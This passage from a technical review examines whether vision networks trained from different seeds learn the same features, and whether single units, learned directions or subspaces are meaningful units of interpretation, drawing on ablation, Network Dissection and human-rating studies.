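This order may explain why networks share some features. If networks acquire features in much the same order, they should all have the early ones and differ mainly in those that emerge shortly before training stops. Hacohen and colleagues found a similar order even across architectures. More powerful networks first learned to classify the images that weaker ones could, then learned others.

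The order in which networks learn images depends partly on the learning method, so it isn't simply a ranking from typical to unusual images. Hacohen and colleagues also tested AdaBoost, a method that combines many simple classifiers. With linear classifiers, it learned the images in a quite different order from the neural networks. On some artificial datasets, and on images with randomly shuffled labels, the order also varied between neural networks because of randomness in training.

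But two networks can learn to classify an image at the same point in training by using different features. In *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation*, Chen and Bonner (2026) tracked features more directly in ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet. They took the principal components of the fully trained network and measured how far each had developed after every epoch. Components with high variance were almost complete after one epoch, while some with low variance did not settle until the last few epochs. Individual units did not divide clearly into those that developed early and those that developed late.

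Together with the link between variance and universality, this fits the idea that networks share the features they learn early in training. The evidence is indirect, because a component that appears late could develop the same way in every network. Testing the idea would require tracking components during training and measuring whether networks trained from other seeds can predict them.

### Limited capacity

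Jiang and colleagues proposed a model in which a network can learn only a limited number of features, c, and is more likely to learn frequent ones. The model has two classes. A share p_d of the images contain a few frequent, "dominant" features, and the other images contain a larger number of infrequent ones. A network classifies an image correctly if it has learned at least one of the image's features, and otherwise guesses.

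In their basic example, p_d is 0.7 and c is 20. Each class has 20 dominant and 180 infrequent features. Half of the network's capacity goes to each class, and 70% of that half goes to dominant features, so the network learns 7 dominant and 3 infrequent features per class. Two networks share an average of 7 × 7/20 = 2.45 dominant features per class, but only 3 × 3/180 = 0.05 infrequent ones.

An image in the first group contains 5 of its class's 20 dominant features. The chance that the network has learned none of them is

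C(13, 5)/C(20, 5) = 0.083,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The other images contain 10 infrequent features each, and the chance that the network has learned none of them is 0.84. The expected accuracy is therefore

0.7 × (1 − 0.083/2) + 0.3 × (1 − 0.84/2) = 0.84.

This model predicts that some features are common across networks and others are rare, but the difference is less sharp than one might expect. In the example, a particular dominant feature appears in only 35% of networks. All networks share the dominant features only if each network has enough capacity to learn all 20 in each class.

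Jiang and colleagues tested the model by predicting when a network's accuracy would stay close to the rate at which two networks agree. As predicted, merging classes barely changed the gap between accuracy and agreement, which was 0.04 to 0.05, while splitting the images by blueness produced gaps of 0.05 to 0.10. This supports the idea that the distribution of features matters, but it doesn't test the assumption that frequent features are easier to learn, which comes from the pooled count described above.

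### More than one sufficient feature

*Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) proposes a multi-view theory, which explains differences between seeds by the redundancy of features rather than their frequency. Suppose a car can be recognised by either its wheels or its headlights, and most photographs of cars show both. A network that happens to learn wheels first will classify nearly all training images correctly, which leaves little pressure to learn headlights. A network trained from another seed may learn headlights first and have little pressure to learn wheels.

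Suppose also that a share μ of images show only one of the two features. A network that has learned only one of them fails on about half of these images, so its error is about 0.5μ. Allen-Zhu and Li proved that a two-layer convolutional network has about this error on data with this structure. They also proved that averaging the outputs of several such networks reduces the error to at most 0.01μ, because another network is likely to have learned a feature that one network missed.

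A single network can recover much of this gain through distillation, in which it learns to reproduce another model's scores instead of the labels. If the ensemble's scores reflect both wheels and headlights, training pushes the new network to learn both. Copying a single network of the same design also helps, with a proven error bound of 0.26μ. In the example, the new network may learn one feature by itself and the other from the network it copies. The chance that both runs miss a given feature is ½ × ½ = ¼.

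To see how fast pooling could add features, suppose that each run learns a certain feature with an independent probability of 0.3. The chance that at least one of five runs learns it is

1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83.

Out of 100 such features, one network would have 30 on average, two would have 51 between them, five would have 83, and ten would have 97. Any two networks would share nine on average. If these features help with classification, combining networks should raise accuracy, and the first few networks added should raise it most.

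Allen-Zhu and Li combined ten networks with different seeds by averaging their outputs. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-100 for three designs, along with the results of training all ten networks together as one large model.

| Network | Average single network | Ten networks averaged | Ten trained together | One distilled from the ten | One distilled from a single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
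| ResNet-28-2 | 76.38% | 81.13% | 73.18% | 79.03% | 78.12% |
| ResNet-34 | 71.66% | 76.85% | 68.88% | 73.74% | 73.14% |
| ResNet-34-2 | 77.01% | 81.48% | 72.99% | 79.23% | 79.07% |

Averaging separately trained networks raised accuracy by 4 to 5 percentage points, while training them together lowered it, so the gain doesn't come from the larger number of units. This fits the theory, because a large model trained as a whole can also stop learning once it has enough features to classify the training images. Averaging ten distilled ResNet-34 networks raised accuracy by about 2 points, compared with about 5 for the originals, as expected if distillation had already given each network most of the available features.

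Averaging might also help if all the networks had the same features but weighted them slightly differently, because their errors would partly cancel. Allen-Zhu and Li argue against this explanation using artificial data drawn from bell-shaped distributions, which have no multi-view structure. Networks trained on these data varied more in accuracy than those trained on CIFAR, yet averaging them brought no benefit. This shows that the structure of the data matters, but not how many features the CIFAR networks share.

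A more direct test is to combine the networks' features instead of their answers, by concatenating their last-layer activations and training a new classifier on the result. A suitable control is a single network whose last layer is as wide as the concatenated layers. The comparison should include a new task as well as the original one, since a feature that is redundant for recognising cars may be essential for another task.

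Jiang and colleagues found more features in the images on which networks disagreed. They argue that this contradicts the multi-view theory, which implies that images with more features should be easier for every network. But their pooled count rises when networks represent an image differently, so it can't show whether the theory is wrong. The theory also defines a feature differently, as a pattern in the input that points to one class, whereas the principal components they counted often appear in many classes.

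The explanations' predictions differ most clearly for features that are frequent but redundant. If capacity is the main limit, most networks should learn a feature that appears in half of all images. Under the multi-view theory, a network may not learn it if another feature already gives the right answer, so seed-specific features could be very common in the data.

### When a shared feature looks seed-specific

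A feature can also seem to depend on the seed because of how researchers compare the networks. Other networks may spread the feature over several units, the feature may have too little variance to detect, the comparison may use too few images to measure it, or the threshold for a match may be too strict. The three large comparisons deal with these problems to different degrees.

| Possible cause | Jiang and colleagues | Chen and Bonner (2025) | Mahner and colleagues |
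|---|---|---|---|
| Spread over several units | Partly excluded, since PCA combines units but can divide a shared plane differently | Excluded for weighted sums of units | Excluded for rotated axes, but not for a dimension that another model splits in two |
| Low variance | Mostly excluded by keeping 50 components | Not excluded | Mostly excluded by keeping 50 dimensions |
| Sampling noise | Not excluded for infrequent features | Not excluded | Reduced by the chance correction, repeated runs and a second set of images |
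| Strict threshold | Not excluded, though other thresholds gave similar overall results | No threshold, but the median hides features that fewer than half of the networks share | Excluded by a continuous score |

None of them fully excludes superposition, which can hide a shared feature from any linear comparison.

Sampling noise is an especially serious problem for rare features. Chen and Bonner fitted each regression to about 700 images and tested it on about 174. A feature that occurs in one image in 200 would appear in about four of their 872 images, and on average in less than one image per test. Its score could be close to 0 even if every network had the feature. They also used other kinds of regression, but this doesn't solve the problem because the number of images stays the same.

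None of these studies shows that the seed-specific features are the infrequent ones. Jiang and colleagues come closest, but their measure of frequency depends on how many networks have the feature. Chen and Bonner show that universality is related to variance rather than frequency. Mahner and colleagues compare models that differ in much more than their seeds. In language models, an SAE latent's frequency only weakly predicted whether it would recur.

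To test properly whether frequency or redundancy determines which features all networks learn, researchers could add small coloured shapes to the training images at known frequencies, from half of the images to one in a thousand. At each frequency, some shapes would be necessary for finding the correct label and others would be redundant. After training 20 copies of the network with different seeds, researchers could test each copy for every shape on new images, with equal numbers of examples for common and uncommon shapes. The copies should differ mainly in the uncommon shapes if frequency is decisive, but also in common shapes they didn't need if redundancy is.

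## Is a single unit a meaningful thing to study?

A unit picked at random from a deep convolutional layer probably has no close counterpart in a network trained from another seed, but it may still be worth studying. A unit can be called meaningful because it recurs across networks, because a person can say what it responds to, or because the network's output depends on it. Researchers test these claims with different experiments, and a unit can pass one test and fail the other two.

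### Why no property guarantees another

If a unit in each of two networks adds wheel and face signals in equal parts, the two units match perfectly, but calling either one a "wheel detector" would be wrong. Strange mixtures seem to occur in real networks. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) generates images that strongly excite a unit. For one unit in AlexNet's fc6 layer, the images showed a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub regardless of the starting point. For other units in the fully connected layers, the images consistently showed one kind of thing, such as an arch or a quail-like bird.

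A unit can also be easy to describe but specific to one seed. One network might have a unit for beds while another represents beds with a pattern over eight units, none of which responds mainly to beds.

A bed unit that appears in every run has no effect on the output if the next layer gives it a weight of zero. Redundancy can hide a unit's effect. If two identical bed units each add 1 to the score for "bedroom", and the network chooses that label when the score is at least 0.5, removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both does. A network may also rely heavily on a unit that nobody can describe, or on one that few other runs learned, such as a headlight detector in the multi-view theory.

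Some of these properties may still tend to occur together. In the models that Mahner and colleagues compared, the most universal dimensions were much easier to interpret than the least universal ones, but a dimension's universality was almost unrelated to how much it mattered to a model's arrangement of images. Those dimensions could be spread over many units, so single units may not show the same pattern.

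### Are units easier to describe than random directions?

The usual way to find out what a unit responds to is to look at the images that excite it most. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, asked whether this method works any better for units than for arbitrary directions. If φ(x) is a layer's activity for image x and eᵢ is the axis of unit i, the method looks for images with the largest values of

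⟨φ(x), eᵢ⟩.

Szegedy and colleagues replaced eᵢ with a random direction v and looked for the images with the largest ⟨φ(x), v⟩. They tested a network trained on handwritten digits and AlexNet, using images not used in training. In both networks, the top images for a random direction seemed to have as much in common as those for a unit. In the digit network, for example, one unit responded to a round stroke at the bottom, and one random direction responded to a loop at the lower left. They concluded that the meaning lies in the whole space of activity and not in the individual units.

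They judged the images by eye and gave no counts or scores. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced this judgement with an automatic measure. They assembled Broden, a collection of images in which people had labeled 1,197 concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, mostly pixel by pixel. For each unit, they set a threshold that its activation exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in all images. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the image and marked the region M where it exceeded the threshold. They then compared M with the region L that people had labeled with a concept:

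IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

This is the intersection over union (IoU), the area the two regions share divided by the area they cover together, with both areas summed over the images. Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04.

That threshold is low. If M and L have the same total area, an IoU of 0.04 means that only about 8% of each overlaps the other. However, M is so small that even a perfect unit may score low. If a concept fills 5% of the area and M, which covers 0.5%, lies entirely inside it, the IoU is only 0.005/0.05, or 0.1.

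Bau and colleagues then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of conv5 in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Units in the rotated layer detected 80% fewer distinct concepts. Partial rotations, of the kind that Khosla and Williams later used to compare networks, reduced the number gradually. The rotation removes no information, because a network can undo it before the next layer and produce the same output. The drop therefore shows that the original units matched the labeled concepts unusually well.

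### Why the two tests disagree

Looking at top images can make almost any direction seem meaningful. Suppose that, in a late layer, all images of the same digit lie close to one point. For any direction v, one of the ten digits' points lies furthest along v, so nearly all the top images show that digit. This fits Szegedy and colleagues' examples, in which the top images for one random direction were nearly all 2s and those for another were nearly all 5s. Single units and random directions would both seem meaningful by this test, whether or not individual units represented features.

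*Network Dissection* uses a stricter test, which requires the active region to overlap with a particular concept across the whole collection. Each rotated direction is a sum over 256 units, with weights typically around 1/√256, or about 0.06. A unit that detects lamps well therefore has little influence on any one rotated direction.

Bau and colleagues based the 80% figure on the number of distinct concepts matched, so ten rotated directions that all matched "sky" would add only one to the total. The number of directions that match something may have fallen by less. Their list of concepts also consists of English words, so a direction that responds reliably to something without a name scores badly.

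In a separate check, Bau and colleagues showed raters 15 images for each unit in an AlexNet trained on scenes, with the most active regions highlighted. Raters decided whether a phrase described most of these regions. The middle columns of the table give the units for which raters accepted a description that people had written in an earlier study. The last column gives the share of those units whose automatic label the raters also accepted.

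| Layer | Units with an accepted human description | Share of the layer | Automatic label also accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 59% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 49% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 64% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 67% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 76% | 71% |

These ratings rely on top images, so they can't show that units are better than random directions. But they suggest that being describable and recurring across networks are different properties. Li and colleagues found that 75% of the conv5 units in their AlexNet had no partner in another copy with a correlation above 0.5. If this figure and the ratings held for the same network, at least half of its conv5 units would be describable but have no such partner. The comparison is rough because one network was trained on scenes and the other on objects.

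Bau and colleagues also trained three more copies of the scene network from different random weights. All had similar numbers of detectors, but this doesn't show that they detected the same concepts or that their units matched. Adding batch normalisation, which standardises each unit's activity during training, greatly reduced the number of detectors while accuracy stayed about the same. Bau and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation lets training rotate the axes more easily. Its effect can't always be this large, because ResNets normally use it and had the most detectors of the four architectures in the study.

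Redesigning the end of the network and tripling the number of conv5 units to 768 produced detectors for many more concepts, while accuracy fell by only 0.5 percentage points. We would expect this if units had been sharing features because the layer was too small, although more units also give more chances to match a concept. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, did not significantly increase the number of concepts with a detector.

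### Concepts that need several filters

A unit can match a concept better than a random direction does and still be a poor detector for it. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, measured how much better a combination of units performs. They called the channels of a convolutional layer filters and, for each concept in Broden, learned a weight w_k for each filter k. Their predicted region for the concept is

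M(x) = σ(Σ w_k · 1[A_k(x) > T_k]),

where A_k is the filter's activation map, T_k is the same kind of threshold as in *Network Dissection*, and 1[…] is 1 where the activation exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The function σ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Using a single filter is the special case in which all the other weights are zero.

In AlexNet, a weighted combination of filters marked the concept's region at least as well as the best single filter for 92% of concepts in conv1 and 76% in conv5. When the task was only to detect whether an image contained the concept, the figures were between 85% and 90% in every layer. Fong and Vedaldi tested on images they hadn't used to learn the weights, so the combination's greater flexibility alone doesn't explain these scores. Most concepts on which the combination did worse had few training examples or covered very small areas.

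The best number of filters depended on the concept and the task. For marking regions with conv5 filters, performance peaked at 8 filters for materials and parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. Deciding whether a concept was present required about 50 filters for most kinds of concept. Later researchers reused the figure of 16 for objects. *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* (2023), for example, compares its own method with versions that use one filter, 16 filters or the whole layer.

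These results show that most of the labeled concepts are distributed, but the network's own features may be more local. If a network has separate units for muzzles, paws and tails, a good dog detector has to combine them. Fong and Vedaldi's weights fit this possibility, since the concepts whose weights were most similar to those for "dog" in the presence task were "muzzle" and "paw". The large number of filters for colours is harder to explain this way, because a colour has no parts.

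The same problem affects their evidence that filters serve several concepts. They assigned each concept to its best single filter and found that some conv1 filters were best for 20 or more. But conv1 had an average of 10.7 concepts per filter, so many filters had to receive several. One conv5 filter that was good at finding sheep, horses and cows seemed to respond to the torsos of farm animals, which could count as a single feature.

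### What happens when a unit is removed

A unit may respond clearly to something without contributing much to the network's answers. Researchers test its contribution by ablation, which usually means setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring how much accuracy the network loses. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, did this in a fully connected network for handwritten digits, a convolutional network for CIFAR-10 and a ResNet50 for ImageNet. They wanted to know whether the units that respond mainly to one class are the most important. They measured each unit's class selectivity as

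(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

where μ_max is its mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean activation for all other classes. A unit that is active for only one class scores 1, and one that responds equally to every class scores 0.

Selective units were no more important than others. In the digit network, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was 0.095. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage, although nearly all of this relationship came from the early layers. Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units might harm performance and that studying them could be misleading.

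Morcos and colleagues also found that networks differ in how much they depend on single units. As they removed more units, networks that had memorised random labels lost accuracy faster than others. They then trained 200 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design and data but different starting weights, data orders and learning rates. The five that performed best on new images withstood the removal of units better than the five that performed worst. Whether a unit matters may therefore depend partly on the training run.

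Class selectivity differs from selectivity for a single feature, as Morcos and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a unit detects fur perfectly and responds equally to the cats, deer, dogs and horses in CIFAR-10, but to nothing else. Its μ_rest is 3/9 of its μ_max, so its class selectivity is only 0.5.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) replied that overall accuracy was the wrong thing to measure. They removed one unit at a time from AlexNet and ResNet18 and recorded the loss of accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene, removing a conv5 unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but lowered accuracy by 23% for youth hostels and 15% for bedrooms. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy for waterfall scenes by 50%. For more than half of the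 conv5 units, removal lowered accuracy by over 10% in at least one class.

The two papers are consistent on overall accuracy. Zhou and colleagues also found that removing selective units tended to cause less overall damage, but removing these units caused the most damage to the class each affected most. This can happen because a selective unit affects so few images. If accuracy on one of 365 classes falls by 23 points, the average falls by only 0.06 points, whereas a one-point fall in every class lowers the average by one point. The objection is weaker for CIFAR-10, where each class makes up a tenth of the images.

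Reporting only the worst of 365 classes makes chance losses look larger. Suppose removing a unit changes the outcome for 5% of the 200 test images in each class, with gains and losses equally likely. The typical net change per class is then about 3 images (√10), but the worst class would lose roughly 5 percentage points by chance. Losses of 23% or 50% are much larger than this, and they occur in the classes we would expect from the unit's top images.

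Zhou and colleagues also compared removing units with removing random directions. To remove a direction, they rotated the layer's activity, set one of the new coordinates to zero and rotated the activity back. Removing units did more damage to particular classes than removing random directions, so the effect depends on the network's own axes. Some of the difference may come from the amount of activity removed, because a random direction mixes all the units and so usually has close to average variance, while a few units may have far more. Comparing units with random directions of equal variance would show how much.

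In another experiment, they trained five copies of the scene network from different seeds. They used the units in three copies to learn how to predict, from a unit's properties, which of the 365 classes suffers most when that unit is removed. The predictions were right 38% to 39% of the time for units in the other two copies. So the link between what a unit responds to and what it contributes holds for new seeds, even if many units have no match in other copies.

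Zhou and colleagues also removed several units one after another, each time choosing the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy for a given class. Removing five conv5 units reduced accuracy for the class by about 28% on average, and removing ten reduced it by more than 40%, while removing random units had almost no effect. Recognising a scene therefore seems to depend on a small group of units more than on one unit or the whole layer. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) also reports that some units are important for most classes, some for particular classes and some for none.

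More recent work on vision Transformers applies the same reasoning to directions learned by sparse autoencoders. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that an explanation should be understandable to people, testable in controlled experiments and precise enough for researchers to change the model's behaviour. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) repeats the warning that coherent top images may not show that a feature influences the output. Learned directions therefore need ablation tests as much as units do.

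### Tests with human observers

Raters may agree that a phrase fits a unit's top images and still be unable to predict its response to new ones. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, tested people's predictions for 80 units in each of nine models. Participants saw images that excited a unit strongly and others that excited it weakly, then chose which of two new images would excite it strongly. They were right for 83% of choices in a ResNet50 and 80% in the Transformer ViT-B/32. Units were no easier to understand in larger models, in models trained on larger datasets, or in models with newer designs or training methods.

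Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*) found that people can score above chance on this test without understanding the unit. They replaced the examples that strongly excite the unit with images from the middle of its range, which contain little information about what it detects. Participants should then have been right half the time, but they were right 60.0% of the time for the ResNet50 and 53.6% for the Transformer. Apparently they could rule out one of the new images because it resembled the examples that weakly excited the unit.

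Colin and colleagues subtract these baselines and conclude that the Transformer's units are in fact easier to understand. But this ranking depends on how we correct for the baselines. Suppose participants understand a share k of the tested units and perform at the baseline g on the rest. Their accuracy is then k + (1 − k)g. Solving for k gives about 57% for both models, so by this calculation neither model's units are clearly easier to understand.

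In their main study, Colin and colleagues tested sparse autoencoder features, rather than units, from the last layers of six vision Transformers. For each of 559 images, they chose the three features estimated to contribute most to a classifier's answer. They showed participants examples of each feature and asked them either to click where it would be active in a new image or to describe it in words. The analysis covered about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

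Clicks at places with average activity scored 50 and clicks at the most active place scored 100. The median was 86 for a Transformer trained on ImageNet labels, but 71 for DINOv2 and 71.4 for SigLIP, which learned without such labels. People who simply clicked on the main object might score above 50, because features that help to classify an image are often active there, so the differences between models are more informative than the scores themselves.

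People's confidence did not reliably reflect their understanding. They were most confident about DINOv2's features, although these had the lowest click scores and the lowest agreement between people's descriptions. Features active in small regions were easier to understand than diffuse ones. Across the six models, average concentration and click scores had a correlation of 0.91. ImageNet accuracy had no significant relationship with how well people understood a model's features, but six models are too few to rule one out.

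This study didn't compare autoencoder features with units. Studies that do compare learned directions with units tend to favour the directions. *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) reports directions in convolutional networks that are more intuitively meaningful than individual neurons. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses a "monosemanticity" score to measure the extent to which a unit or latent responds to only one kind of thing, and checks it in a large human study. Autoencoders raised the score, mainly by making activity sparser and providing more latents.

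The size of this advantage depends on the measure. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) adapted a test from language models to images. They divided images into patches and had a model caption each patch. A language model received the captions and the latent's activations for five images and proposed an explanation of the latent. Another language model used this explanation to predict the activations for ten other images, five that strongly activated the latent and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.

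Chiaburu and colleagues validated their score against human judgement, as the 2025 study had done for its monosemanticity score. But the two scores did not correlate with each other or with common measures such as sparsity and reconstruction accuracy, so agreement with human judgement in one experiment does not show that a score measures interpretability in general. Claims that autoencoder latents are easier to understand than units need to specify what people could do with the latents, such as name them, find them in an image or predict their activity.

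### Units, directions or subspaces?

For convolutional networks, the best argument for studying units is that, in separate tests, rotating the axes reduces the number of labeled concepts with a detector, the damage that a single removal does to particular classes, and the match with other networks. Some units, called Rosetta Neurons, also recur across very different models. Units can be studied without further training, unlike the latents of a sparse autoencoder. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020) uses units to show which visual concepts a network relies on for each kind of scene, but notes that this depends on interpretable units emerging during training.

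In *Toy Models of Superposition*, giving the hidden units a nonlinear function made many of them each represent a single feature, which the paper offers as a reason why studying neurons can work in some circumstances. Other units still represented mixtures of features. According to Colin and colleagues, later work by Zimmermann and others traced most of the differences between models to a minority of units that are very hard to interpret, and linked these units to superposition. Studying only the clearest units may therefore give a researcher a misleading picture of the layer.

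Learned directions can represent features that no single unit represents. *Net2Vec* provides the clearest evidence in vision, because its combinations of filters represented most concepts better than the best single filter did. Directions are also a more natural choice than single units in the residual stream of a vision Transformer, where Kapoor and colleagues found no preference for the original axes. However, choosing among infinitely many directions is difficult. A method that uses labels, such as *Net2Vec*, finds directions for concepts people chose in advance, and the network may not use them. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels, but two runs on the same layer can give different dictionaries of directions.

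The effect of a direction may also depend on how strong the activity along it is, as *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) points out. Suppose a unit in the next layer computes ReLU(s − 1), where s is that strength. The unit outputs 0 when s is 0.8, but 0.6 when s doubles to 1.6. Making a feature stronger can therefore activate parts of the network that it didn't affect before, so the direction alone isn't enough to predict the effect.

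The argument for subspaces starts from the fact that an experiment on single units can miss a feature that the network does represent. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) proposes a method that exchanges part of the activity between two inputs. If h_base and h_source are the layer's activities for the two inputs, the exchange gives

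h_new = h_base + UUᵀ(h_source − h_base),

where the columns of U are perpendicular directions of length 1 that span the chosen subspace. If the subspace carries one property, the network should now respond as if that property alone had changed.

We can apply this to the earlier network B, whose units are (f1 + f2)/√2 and (f1 − f2)/√2, with f1 for wheels and f2 for faces. Let the base image contain only a face and the source image only a wheel, so the activities are (0.71, −0.71) and (0.71, 0.71). Exchanging the first unit changes nothing because its value is the same for both images. Exchanging the second unit adds the wheel but also removes the face, so no single-unit exchange can add the wheel and keep the face. Exchanging the activity along the wheel direction, (1, 1)/√2, adds the wheel and keeps the face, giving (1.41, 0).

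Some properties need more than one direction. For example, the orientation of an edge can lie on a circle, which two autoencoders may describe with different latents. If we exchange the whole plane, we don't have to choose between their descriptions, because rotating the directions within the plane doesn't change UUᵀ. Exchanging the plane also fits the evidence that unstable latents can lie in subspaces that recur across seeds. Chiaburu and colleagues cite several studies in which concepts occupy spaces of different dimensions or interact with one another. They also cite a 2026 proposal by Bhalla and others to study curved sets of activity, called concept manifolds, instead of individual directions.

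But a subspace can be too large to explain anything. Exchanging a whole layer always makes the network give the source image's answer if all later activity is computed from that layer, so we learn nothing about how the layer represents the image. Superposition makes it hard to find a smaller subspace that works. In the toy network that fits five features into two dimensions as a pentagon, the directions of neighbouring features have a cosine similarity of 0.31. Exchanging the activity along one feature's direction therefore changes the other features too, and the only larger subspace is the whole layer.
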